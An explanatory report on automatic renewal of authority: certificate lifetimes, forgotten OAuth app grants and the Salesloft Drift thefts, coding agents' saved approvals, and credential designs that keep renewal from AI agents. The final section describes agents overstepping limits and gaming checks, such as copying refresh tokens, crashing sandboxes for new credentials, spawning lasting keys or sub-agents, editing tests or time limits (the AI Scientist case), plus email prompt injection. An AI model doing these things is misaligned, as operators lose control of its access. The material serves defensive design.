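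Checking also slows browsing, because one page may load material from dozens of domains, each with its own certificate. Even a browser that checks may get old information, since the rules allow an issuer's answer to stay valid for up to ten days.

A browser can enforce a certificate's end date without checking with anyone else. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree the rules, called this enforcement "incredibly reliable" in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), and gave the weakness of revocation as one reason for shorter lifetimes. The forum's first rules let certificates last 60 months. The maximum later fell to 39 months and then 825 days, and in 2020 browsers began enforcing a limit of 398 days.

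### One automated renewal

The usual way to automate renewal is a protocol called ACME, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment. A typical renewal takes four steps:

1. The website's software asks the issuer for a certificate for the domain. It signs the request with the key of its account at the issuer.
2. The issuer replies with a random value. The software must publish it somewhere that only a person or program in control of the domain should be able to use, such as a page on the site or a record in the domain name system (DNS).
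3. The issuer looks for the value. It must also look from distant points on the network, so that an attacker who diverts traffic near the issuer cannot easily fool it. Since June 2026 the forum has required at least four of these points, and with four, no more than one may fail to confirm the result.
4. The issuer signs a new certificate, and the software installs it.

An issuer that has checked the domain recently may skip steps 2 and 3.

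Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. For a 90-day certificate, this means renewing on day 60, which leaves 30 days to fix a failed renewal, compared with 15 days for a 45-day certificate.

The issuer treats a renewal much like a first request. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* has a chapter on renewal with seven headings, including who may request one and under what circumstances, and the entry under each is "No stipulation". The rules require some technical checks, such as checks for weak keys, but don't require the issuer to ask whether anyone still wants the site.

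### Shorter certificates and fresher checks

Ballot SC-081v3, which the forum adopted in April 2025, shortens both how long a certificate lasts and how long an issuer may reuse an old domain check. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

The last column below adds the two limits to give the maximum age of the domain check behind a certificate that browsers still accept.

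| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check | Oldest possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Suppose a shop's server passes a domain check on 1 March 2030, and the shop sells the domain the next day. The shop's software can reuse that check through 11 March to get another certificate. A certificate issued on 11 March can last until 27 April, nearly two months after the sale.

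If the forum had cut the certificate lifetime to 47 days but still allowed a domain check to be reused for 398 days, one check could have supported nine certificates in a row. The shop's software could have kept renewing for more than a year after the sale, and its last certificate could have expired 445 days after the check. Renewals would have been more frequent, but most would not have involved a new check of the domain.

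Only the reuse period limits how old the evidence can be when a certificate is renewed, and browsers then accept the certificate until it expires. When certificates are very short-lived, reuse can account for most of the evidence's age. A six-day certificate under a 30-day reuse period could rest on evidence 36 days old by the time it expires. Halving the certificate's lifetime would reduce that maximum by three days, while cutting the reuse period to seven hours would reduce it by almost 30.

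Let's Encrypt plans to go further than the forum requires. Its default certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, though any subscriber could choose six-day ones. Let's Encrypt will reduce the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. It will also cut how long it can reuse a check from 30 days to 10, and then to seven hours. The maximum age of the check behind a default certificate will therefore fall from 120 days to 74, and then to a little over 45.

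### Certificates that outlived a change of owner

Ma and colleagues measured how often certificates went stale under the older, longer limits. They collected about 5 billion certificates from public logs and compared them with registration records for .com and .net domains. They counted a certificate as stale if it was still valid when someone registered its lapsed domain again, because the former owner could still hold the private key.

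They found 7.7 million of these certificates. They also counted certificates whose private key someone else had obtained, and certificates that the hosting network Cloudflare still controlled after a customer left. They then calculated how many stale days (days on which a certificate stayed valid after the change) a shorter maximum lifetime would have removed.

| What changed | Period measured | Stale certificates | Median time left | Stale days removed by a 90-day limit | By a 45-day limit |
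|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The domain's owner | To July 2021 | 7.7 million | 90 days | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| The hosting company (Cloudflare only) | August–October 2022 | 854,000 | 300 days | 75.3% | 97.7% |
| Who had the private key | October 2021–May 2023 | 286,000 | 398 days | 75.2% | 89.6% |

These counts are probably too low. The method misses direct sales of a domain from one owner to the next, and it covers only one hosting network. But a stale certificate only makes abuse possible, and the study did not measure whether anyone misused one. To impersonate the site, a former owner would also have to intercept its visitors' traffic. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1% were linked to malware or phishing at a time when the former owner could have misused the certificate.

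In estimating the gains from a shorter limit, Ma and colleagues assumed that nobody would have renewed a stale certificate if it had expired sooner. With automatic renewal, this is reasonable for a sold domain once the earlier check is too old to reuse, because the seller's software can no longer publish the issuer's random value. It is less reasonable when a key has been stolen without the owner's knowledge. The owner's software will pass every check, and if it keeps the same key, the thief can use the new certificate too.

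Automation can also increase the number of stale certificates. An owner about to sell a domain would probably not order another certificate by hand, but software will renew up to the day of the sale. Ma and colleagues call automated issuance "a double-edged sword" because it is also the only proven way to shorten certificate lifetimes.

Automatic renewal can still stop a holder if the issuer checks a fact that the holder cannot fake and that fact changes. The sale of a domain is one such change, and no one has to report it to the issuer.

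### A DNS record that authorises every renewal

In DNS-01, the ordinary DNS version of the check, the software publishes a new random value each time. Frank's *DNS-PERSIST-01* announced an alternative for Let's Encrypt in February 2026. In this version, the domain owner publishes one lasting record that names the issuer and the account that may obtain certificates. The issuer looks up the same record at later renewals, so the owner doesn't have to change anything.

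There is a good security reason for this. With DNS-01, the renewal software needs permission to edit the domain's DNS records, and large organisations often copy the credentials for this to many machines. An attacker who steals them gains a great deal of control over the domain. With a lasting record, the software needs only the key for its account with the issuer. Frank acknowledges that protecting this key then becomes "the central concern".

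A lasting record is weaker evidence of control than DNS-01, which shows that the applicant can change the domain's DNS records now. The lasting record shows only that someone could change them once and that nobody has removed it since. Requiring the record to still be there will often stop a former owner, because a buyer who sets up new DNS records will usually leave the old one out. It won't stop a contractor whom the company authorised three years ago and then forgot, or a seller whose buyer copies the old DNS records without looking at them.

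The CA/Browser Forum (2026) lets an issuer rely on one check of a lasting record for at most 10 days, while other methods currently allow 200 days. The shorter limit keeps the evidence more recent, but the issuer does the checking, and if the owner does nothing, the issuer assumes it still has permission.

An owner can add an end date to the record, in a field called *persistUntil*. Without one, the authorisation lasts indefinitely. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026) specifies that the end date does not affect checks the issuer has already made, so certificates can outlast it. An issuer could check the record on its last day, issue a certificate 10 days later, and give it the maximum lifetime. Under the current limit, that certificate would expire 210 days after the owner's chosen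 date. From March 2029, the gap will be 57 days.

The draft also lets an issuer approve a request without first sending the software a challenge, if the issuer finds a suitable record. Heurich and colleagues note that the challenge might have given someone a chance to notice a compromised account. They recommend that issuers notify account holders of activity or keep logs of it.

Let's Encrypt had aimed to offer the method to the public in the second quarter of 2026. Jim Pingle later reported finding it only in Let's Encrypt's test environment. He was replying to a feature request from Yoni D in *ACME*, on the issue tracker for the pfSense firewall.

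### Stopping a certificate by cancelling its renewal

In another design, the issuer handles renewal instead of the website. *RFC 8739*, by Sheffer, Lopez and colleagues, describes a single order for a series of certificates, each lasting perhaps one to three days. The domain owner passes the domain check and places the order. The issuer then publishes each new certificate at an agreed address before the previous one expires.

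The owner stops the series by sending the issuer a signed cancellation. Ordinary revocation isn't available, and the issuer must answer a revocation request with an error. Each order must also have an end date, which no certificate in the series may outlast, so the series ends even if the owner forgets about it. That date may be far off, though, and the standard's example of an issuer's settings allows orders of up to a year.

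Cancellation is not immediate, because the issuer must publish the next certificate no later than halfway through the life of the current one. Sheffer and colleagues give an example with four-day certificates:

| Certificate | Valid from, and available from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 January | 14 January |
| Second | 11 January | 18 January |
| Third | 15 January | 20 January |

The second certificate is valid for seven days because the issuer backdates it by three, which helps visitors whose clocks run slow. If the owner cancels on 10 January, before the second certificate is issued, the last certificate expires on 14 January, about four days later. If the owner cancels on 11 January, just after the second certificate is issued, the last certificate expires on 18 January, about seven days later.

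The design is most useful when a website's owner lets another company serve the site, as many do with a content delivery network, which keeps copies of a site close to its visitors. The network collects each new certificate from the agreed address without needing the account key that controls the order. It can use the certificates for months, but the owner can cancel the order, and the network cannot restart it.

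The owner still has to cancel the series to stop it before the order ends. The standard does not require a new domain check for each certificate, so a series could continue after the domain is sold, although an issuer that browsers trust must also follow the forum's limits on reusing earlier checks. Every certificate in the series has the same public key, so a thief who copies the private key can use each new certificate until the owner cancels or the order ends.

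### Who can cut a site off

The domain registry, the company that runs a domain ending, as Verisign does for .com and .net, has the most direct power over a site. If it withdraws a name, visitors can no longer find the site once old copies of its address expire, usually within hours or days. The site's software also fails its next domain check. Another registry cannot restore the name, so the owner has to start again under a different name.

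An issuer can revoke a certificate or refuse to issue the next one. The forum requires issuers to revoke within 24 hours if they have evidence that someone has compromised the private key. Issuers have up to five days to revoke for several other reasons, including misuse of the certificate, a serious breach of the issuer's terms, and a court ruling that the owner may no longer use the domain. The forum makes revocation optional for the shortest-lived certificates, including six-day ones, so an issuer may only be able to refuse the next certificate.

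If one issuer refuses a site, its owner can switch to another, probably within minutes, since the renewal software needs little more than a new account. Every issuer that browsers trust would have to refuse the site to keep it from getting a certificate.

The domain owner can stop renewals through DNS. Removing the lasting record stops them only once the issuer's last check is too old to reuse. A CAA record, which lists the issuers that may issue certificates for the domain, works faster. Issuers must check this record before issuing a certificate, and they may rely on the answer for only eight hours, or for the record's cache time if that is longer. If the owner leaves the old issuer off the list, its renewals normally stop the same day. Certificates already in use remain valid until they expire. From March 2027, issuers must also obey CAA records that name particular accounts, which will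 let an owner shut out one forgotten contractor without changing issuers.

The account holder who starts the renewals may not be the domain owner. Many hosting companies obtain and renew certificates for their customers and keep the private keys. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which customers of content delivery networks could not revoke certificates issued on their behalf. A customer who leaves can prevent further renewals by pointing the domain elsewhere, but has to trust the old host not to misuse the last certificate.

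### Why issuers prefer not to judge content

An issuer could make each renewal depend on what the site does, but Aas gave several reasons not to. Issuers see little of a site's content, and the content can change much faster than certificates do. Visitors also learn very little from a refusal, whereas a browser can warn them about a specific dangerous page. A criminal whom one issuer turns away can try another, so the most permissive issuer determines how much protection the public gets. Almost every site now needs a certificate, so a mistaken refusal could silence a lawful speaker.

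From its launch until 10 January 2019, Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked each domain against Google's Safe Browsing list and refused sites that Google had flagged for phishing or malware. Aas described this as a concession to people who were not yet comfortable with issuers giving up that role.

Netcraft, which sells anti-phishing services, argued in 2017 that the scale of misuse justified a larger role for certificate issuers. In the first three months of that year, it blocked phishing attacks hosted on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates. It blocked 19,700 of those sites entirely, and 61% of these had certificates from Let's Encrypt.

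Let's Encrypt was still checking Google's list at the time, so Netcraft's numbers also show how much a check at issuance can miss. Many of these sites probably got their certificates before they began phishing or before Google noticed. With 90-day certificates, the next check could come two or three months later, when a phishing campaign may well be over.

The forum's rules still give issuers some role in such questions. When someone reports a problem with a certificate, the issuer must investigate within 24 hours. In deciding when to revoke the certificate, it should give more weight to a police complaint about illegal activity than to a consumer's complaint about an undelivered order.

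Shorter lifetimes weaken Aas's argument about the slowness of certificates. An issuer that checked content at every renewal could act on a six-day certificate within a week, so slowness is less of an obstacle than it was in 2015. But a mistaken refusal would also take effect within a week, even in browsers that never check for revocation, which strengthens another of Aas's arguments. Owners would have less time to appeal or find another issuer, and changing issuers would not help if the large ones all relied on the same list of bad sites.

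## App permissions that outlast the user's attention

When a person connects an app to an email account, the provider often asks for permission once and then renews the app's access for as long as the app keeps requesting it. Many people forget some of the apps they have connected, and few check the list. Certificate issuers, by contrast, recheck a domain from time to time, even if they never ask whether anyone still wants the site.

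### One click on "Allow"

Suppose Maria connects a travel app to her Gmail account so it can find booking confirmations and put flights in her calendar. The app sends her browser to Google, which shows a consent screen with the app's name and the permissions it is requesting. Maria clicks "Allow". The app's server receives its tokens and saves the refresh token in a database, and Maria closes the tab.

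From then on the server can read her mail without her, because she has given it *offline access*. "Offline" refers to the user, and the program may keep fetching new access tokens while she is away. OpenID Connect has a standard permission for this called *offline_access*, which Microsoft's consent screen describes as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Many useful programs need it. A backup service, for example, has to run when its customer isn't watching.

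After a year Maria stops travelling and deletes the app from her phone. The refresh token is still on the company's server, and Google doesn't cancel it when she deletes the app. If the server renews its access every hour, it will have done so about 26,000 times by three years after her click. By then another company may have bought the app and its database.

Maria can end the access by removing the app on her Google account page. She might also end it by accident if she changes her account password, because Google then cancels refresh tokens that can reach Gmail. Google also drops refresh tokens after six months without use, but this server uses its token every hour. Google never has to ask Maria whether she still wants the app, and the hourly renewals give her no reason to think about it.

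### What people remember about connected apps

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared what Google users remembered about connecting apps with the apps listed on their accounts. In a first survey of 432 people, 52% recalled giving an outside app access to their Google account. For a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read their list of connected apps. Of these people, 95 had said they had never connected an app or weren't sure, but the extension found at least one on 52 of their accounts.

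Two thirds of the 214 people had at least one connected app. Those who did had a median of three, and one person had 49. The median connection was 142 days old, and the oldest had lasted 2,519 days, or almost seven years. The most common permission only let an app edit the user's Google Play Games activity, so a forgotten connection was often much less serious than Maria's.

Balash and colleagues then asked the people with connected apps about their oldest app, their newest and one picked at random:

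| Answer | Oldest app | Random app | Newest app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered authorising it | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Had used it that day or in the previous week | 51% | 34% | 43% |
| Wanted to keep it | 76% | 60% | 56% |
| Wanted to remove it | 20% | 27% | 30% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but nothing suggests that people want their oldest permissions least. An app that someone has kept for years may well be one they open every day. Recent use was a better guide than age, as the odds that a person wanted to remove an app were about six times lower if they had used it within the past month.

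A third of the people with connected apps could not remember authorising at least one of the apps they were shown, and about half had not known that at least one could access their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find it still connected. Four in five said they rarely or never reviewed the list of connected apps. Google's page did not show when they had last used each app, which made it harder to identify the ones they no longer used.

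After looking at the list, 43% of the participants with apps said they wanted to remove at least one. Balash and colleagues did not track whether they did, and warn that participants may have overstated their intentions to please the researchers.

The original consent, which can renew automatically for years, was not always a careful decision either. One participant recalled, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." Others mistakenly assumed that Google had vetted any app that used its consent screen.

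### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used permissions of this kind to take data from hundreds of companies. The companies had put a chatbot called Drift on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Salesloft, which owned Drift, held the tokens for those connections.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage site, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The thieves searched the data for passwords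 and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce mentioned only a "small number of customers". The thieves had credentials that Salesforce had issued for a connection its customers had approved, so they did not need a flaw in Salesforce.

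Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the theft. The thieves entered its Salesforce account late on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out how much data it held and how fast they could copy it. On 17 August they exported the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare later found that the stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens that customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

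Salesloft and Salesforce ended the thefts from Salesforce on 20 August by revoking every active access and refresh token for Drift. This cut off all the connections at once, including those of companies that did not yet know about the theft, such as Cloudflare, which heard about it only on 23 August. Google separately revoked the tokens for Drift's email product. Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the remaining affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves, service by service.

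Salesloft's first notice also asked Drift administrators to reconnect to Salesforce by logging in and authorising the app again. It mentioned a security issue but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, not the theft of tokens. Investigators later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. An administrator who followed the instructions on 20 August therefore gave Drift a new token about two weeks before that period ended. This renewal was a fresh decision, but the administrator made it without knowing about the theft.

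An end date on each permission probably wouldn't have prevented the thefts for most victims. Cloudflare was still using the chatbot and would presumably have renewed its permission. An end date would have helped companies that had stopped using Drift but left it connected. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the security company SpyCloud as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet a Drift token still worked on its Salesforce data. SpyCloud didn't say when it had stopped being a customer, so this is only suggestive evidence.

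In response, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside services every week, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen one. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time under stricter controls, so a forgotten service would stay disconnected unless someone at Cloudflare asked for it back.

In 2026, a similar theft affected Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker compromised Context.ai, an AI tool used by a Vercel employee, and used it to take over the employee's Google Workspace account. Trend Micro, a security company, attributes the takeover to stolen OAuth tokens and says the intrusion began around February, two months before Vercel disclosed it. The attacker gained access to some customers' project settings, which can include passwords and keys.

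The Vercel case is weaker evidence about forgotten permissions because Vercel says the employee used the tool. The security firm Penligent reports that Context.ai called the affected product deprecated, meaning it was being phased out. If so, at least one token for it still worked.

### Approvals saved by coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask before running a sensitive command, and some let the programmer approve similar commands from then on. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eight such agents to find out what the agents save after an approval and when they reuse it. The researchers then checked their reading by running the agents' own approval systems.

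Four of the eight save a rule that allows later actions. After the agent had completed 64 harmless tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured how many actions that would have needed approval on a fresh installation no longer did.

| Agent | What a later action must match | Actions that no longer needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool, such as the command line | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
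| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within the same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. If a programmer using Gemini CLI permanently approves a change to who can read one note, the tool saves a rule for *chmod*, the command that changes file permissions. The agent can then use *chmod* on other files without asking.

Of the other four agents, Cline and Continue rely on configuration settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, and Aider saves refusals.

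Codex's rules are fairly narrow, but they apply in every project on the computer. A saved rule contains the start of the command and the word "allow". It does not include the task, the project or the programmer's reason, and Zhang and colleagues' example has no end date. If a programmer permanently approves *python3*, the command that runs Python programs, so that Codex can tidy a spreadsheet in March, Codex can use the same approval in an unfamiliar project in November.

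An app with a refresh token at least has to return to the issuer, which can refuse to renew its access. A saved approval with no end date never comes up for renewal, so the programmer has to remember to delete it. Even a rule that matches the exact command can become outdated, because the command may run a file that has since changed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, saved approvals made attacks on several agents more likely to succeed, because the agents no longer stopped to ask.

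Without saved approvals, a programmer would have to answer the same question many times a day, and an agent that runs on a schedule at night would have nobody to ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents save the relevant circumstances along with each approval and ask again when those change, but they don't say which circumstances an agent would need to save.

### End dates, unused-app resets and reminders

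The simplest remedy is to put an end date on the consent itself. Watson's draft would let an issuer tell programs when consent expires. In the second survey by Balash and colleagues, 59% of participants said that if Google required them to reapprove their apps, they would want to do so once a year, and 29% preferred once a month. With a yearly limit, an unwanted app would stay connected for another six months on average.

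More than half of the connections in the survey were less than a year old, so a yearly limit would also have missed them. Many of the requests it produced would have been about apps that people liked, since three quarters of participants wanted to keep their oldest app. People who approve nearly every request may stop reading them.

Since Android 11, which Google released in 2020, Android phones have instead withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as camera or location access, from apps that nobody has used for a few months. A user who returns to the app can grant them again. This reset avoids interrupting people about apps they use regularly. If Balash and colleagues' participants are typical, it also targets the apps people are most likely to want removed. But it covers only permissions on the phone, so it would not affect the refresh token on the travel company's server.

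Google could apply a similar rule to connected accounts, but it would have to decide what counts as use. One participant wanted Google to show both when the person last used an app and when the app last used the person's data. Maria last used her travel app two years ago, but the app last used her data within the past hour. A rule based on the app's requests is an ordinary idle limit. Balash and colleagues suggest expiring apps that their users have stopped using or that have made no recent requests. Only the first condition would apply to Maria's app.

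A rule based on Maria's own use is harder to enforce. Google can see when she signs in to a service through her Google account, but it may not see her open an app she is already signed in to. The company behind the app could report her use, but it has an interest in keeping its access. The rule would also disconnect programs that people want but rarely open, such as a backup service.

Deleting an app from a phone is a clearer signal. Balash and colleagues propose that deleting an app should trigger a notice offering to end its access to the account as well. Maria would have received that notice two years earlier, when she decided she no longer needed the app. The notice would not help with programs that were never on the phone, which include most services that companies connect to each other.

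Reminders are easier to introduce because they don't break anything. In the survey, 55% of participants wanted a monthly email asking them to review their apps, and 37% wanted a yearly one. But the travel app keeps its access if Maria ignores the email, whereas it loses access if she ignores a request to reapprove it.

Reminders and reapproval requests work only if people keep reading them. Participants with connected apps had six on average, so reapproving each app monthly would mean 72 decisions a year. The participant with 49 apps would face 588. Balash and colleagues suggest asking about one app at a time and showing which apps have gone unused, which would give people a basis for deciding.

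Just over half of the participants agreed that apps should ask for approval every time they access the account. A program that checks for new mail every five minutes would then have to ask 288 times a day.

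## Keeping renewal out of an AI agent's reach

An AI agent combines a language model, which chooses the actions, with ordinary software that carries them out. Surapani and colleagues point out that the part that chooses an action can be separate from the part that holds the credential. An operator can therefore keep the refresh token where the model can't read it. This stops a misbehaving agent from copying the token, but it doesn't give the agent's access an end date.

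### Four places to keep the power to renew

The mailbox agent could get its next token in four ways. Its refresh token might be in a file or conversation that the model can read. A library or helper process might hold the refresh token and use it to renew access for the agent. An outside broker might hold it and add a credential to each of the agent's requests. Or a person might have to approve the next period of access.

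| Where the power sits | Who can start a renewal | Who can refuse it | What a misbehaving agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files or context | The agent, or anyone who copies the token | The issuer | Renew from another machine, pass copies to other agents or leak the token |
| A helper process | The helper, usually on a timer | The issuer, or whoever can stop the helper | Keep using the tokens it receives, or tamper with a helper that runs under the same account |
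| An outside broker | The broker, when the agent sends a request | The broker or the issuer | Keep sending requests that the broker approves automatically, or find a way around it |
| A person | Only the person, though the agent can ask | The person or the issuer | Mislead the person, or operate the approval screen itself |

### Credentials that the agent can read

Many agents can read the credentials they use. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

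If the mailbox agent can read its refresh token, it can copy the token to another server. The company might then switch off the agent's machine and believe the agent has stopped, while the copied token is still used to renew access every hour. The issuer can still cancel the token, but someone has to know that this is necessary.

Other software on the machine can take the token too. In 2025, according to Ganesan, malicious versions of the programming tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

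Some designers would still let agents hold refresh tokens so that the agents can work while the user is offline. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) contrasts one such proposal with a design that keeps refresh tokens in a vault and gives the agent only short-lived tokens. Sweeney presents the two as "alternative positions on whether agents may hold long-lived credentials at all".

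### A helper that refreshes on a timer

A helper can keep the refresh token from the model without changing how often the agent's access renews. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, so that an instruction hidden in an email cannot trick it into revealing them. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

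The same draft describes renewal as the "automatic refresh of short-lived credentials before expiration". Both rules are sensible, but an agent that follows them can keep its access for years without seeing a token. Kasselman and colleagues want the issuer to assess the agent's software and surroundings at each renewal, but they leave the choice of checks to each operator, and an unwanted agent on an unchanged machine may well pass.

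The helper also needs protection from the agent. A coding agent that runs commands under the same user account may be able to read the helper's files or request tokens from it. Ganesan's helper would sign requests only for processes it had launched. But most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, and Ganesan concedes that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check.

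Restarting an agent can also renew its access. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated sandboxes, issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones. Any copies the agent has made then stop working. But if other software automatically restarts crashed sandboxes, an agent could get new credentials by causing a crash. Deleting the sandbox is safer because a frozen agent then cannot resume.

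### Brokers and token vaults

A broker moves the refresh token off the agent's machine altogether. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, describes three versions:

- **Proxy.** The agent sends each request to the broker, which adds the real credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. The agent never holds a credential for the service, but every request takes an extra trip, and all of them fail if the broker does.
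- **Short-lived tokens.** The broker uses the real credential to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes, and the agent presents that token to the service. Hartman recommends this version where the service supports it.
- **Scheduled cancellation.** Some services offer only long-lived keys. The broker gives the agent the real key and schedules its cancellation, but if the cancellation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely.

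Sweeney's design is a proxy with a vault. The agent holds a token that works only at the broker. The token's recommended lifetime is 15 minutes, and the maximum is an hour.

Suppose the company puts its mailbox agent behind a proxy. Every five minutes the agent asks the broker to check for new mail. When the broker's access token has expired, the broker exchanges the refresh token for another one and forwards the request. No email can trick the model into revealing the refresh token, because the model has never had it. But the agent's own requests keep setting off renewals, so the grant is as endless as it was when the token sat in a file. **Hiding the refresh token protects the secret, and something else has to end the grant.**

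A broker does make it easier to end the grant, because an operator can block the agent's requests in one place, as with Okta's gateway. Sweeney's draft requires the broker to invalidate a cancelled token within one second and everything derived from it within five, but Sweeney reports no measurements of whether a working system meets these limits.

Hartman goes further and makes the agent's tokens non-renewable. When one expires, the agent has to prove its identity and submit a new request. The broker keeps the agent's written justification only for later investigations and doesn't use it to decide, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help the agent get access. One component makes the decision and another handles the credentials, so an attacker who takes over the first doesn't get the credentials.

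But the broker automatically approves low-risk requests that match the policy and the agent's usual behaviour, in under 10 milliseconds. Riskier or unusual requests go to a person. Hartman's example token lasts 60 seconds, so an agent that works around the clock could obtain 1,440 "non-renewable" tokens a day. A forgotten agent that does the same thing every day matches its usual behaviour, so the broker could keep approving its low-risk requests.

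Sweeney sets the limit on the user's consent. The broker has to ask for consent again when it has expired, the agent requests broader access, the agent's operator has changed, or a security event has led to a policy review. Expiry will eventually stop a forgotten agent, but Sweeney sets no maximum duration for the consent, only a one-hour cap on the tokens. The check for a new operator is weak because the broker gets the operator's name from an optional statement that the agent signs itself.

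None of this helps if the agent can reach the service without going through the broker. Hartman therefore recommends firewall rules that block direct connections, and says agents must have no network route to the vault. An agent that finds an old key in another program's settings may still bypass the broker.

A broker is also an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers added a credential stealer to LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. Hartman reports that attackers in the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities.

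### A mandate that only a person can sign

Ganesan's design lets software renew tokens up to a date that a person has signed. It borrows from passkeys. A phone or computer stores a passkey for one particular site, and the device's owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint, to sign in.

1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key for the agent in secure hardware. Each key works with only one service.
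2. A person reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do and signs it with their own passkey. This signed statement, the mandate, lists the permitted services and actions and has an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request.
4. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

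The mailbox agent could get a new token every 15 minutes under a 90-day mandate without involving anyone. On day 90, the authenticator would stop signing. The agent could ask for a new mandate but couldn't sign one, because the passkey is on a person's phone. An agent may start other agents only if its mandate allows it, and their mandates must not last longer than its own.

The mandate can also list actions that need approval each time, such as publishing a software package. The approver sees the exact action on their own device, and the approval covers only that action. This is safer than an approval button on a computer the agent controls, since the agent might press it.

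Ganesan compared the design with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. These judgments are untested because Ganesan has not built the full system. The design also sets no maximum length for a mandate, so a busy manager could sign one for ten years.

### Indirect ways for an agent to keep its access

An agent that can't renew its own token may have ordinary permissions that achieve the same thing.

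An agent that manages cloud accounts may be allowed to create keys or new accounts, which have their own lifetimes and can keep working after the agent's access expires. Sub-agents can also outlast the agent that started them, as in Deochake's example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends passing the stop signal to sub-agents and rechecking their authority at every privileged action.

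New identities can also defeat a limit on renewals. Under Sweeney's draft, agents should create a new key for each session, and the broker must not reject an identity just because it is unfamiliar. If the broker allowed each identity ten renewals, an agent could start a new session and get ten more. The broker would instead have to count all renewals made under the user's consent.

A coding agent may be able to edit the script that renews its tokens, or the file that sets when its access ends. Sakana AI reported an early example in 2024. Its AI Scientist, a system that wrote and ran its own experiments, hit a time limit and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The system was trying to finish its task, and the limit was in code it could change.

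Finally, an agent may supply the evidence for its own renewal. Suppose a company extends a coding agent's access whenever its code passes the tests. If the agent can edit the tests, it can influence the decision without touching the refresh token or the renewal script.

### A fixed number of renewals

The simplest way to stop endless renewal is to set a maximum that nobody can raise later. *ERC-8370* proposes this for software contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that limit what AI agents may do. When someone creates an agent, the contract would permanently record the length of each period, the number of periods and the final end date. A guardian would then decide whether the agent gets its next period.

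However well the agent performs, its access ends after at most *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of periods and *p* is the length of each. With twelve 30-day periods, that is 360 days. If the guardian refuses the next period, the agent stops when the current one ends, at most 30 days later.

The guardian can answer only yes or no. The developer who proposed this doesn't want a guardian to reward a successful agent with a later end date, because a control system shouldn't judge whether an agent deserves more time. Anyone who still needs the agent after day 360 has to create a new one with a new grant, which leaves a visible, dated record.

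The plan is not yet in use. The existing contract has a setting meant to make an agent's access depend on renewal, but the developer acknowledges that the contract never reads it.

The developer also worries about agents that create other agents. Suppose a parent agent's first period ends on day 30, and on day 20 it creates a child with a 30-day period of its own. If the guardian refuses to renew the parent, the child could continue until day 50, unless the contract also cuts short the child's current period.

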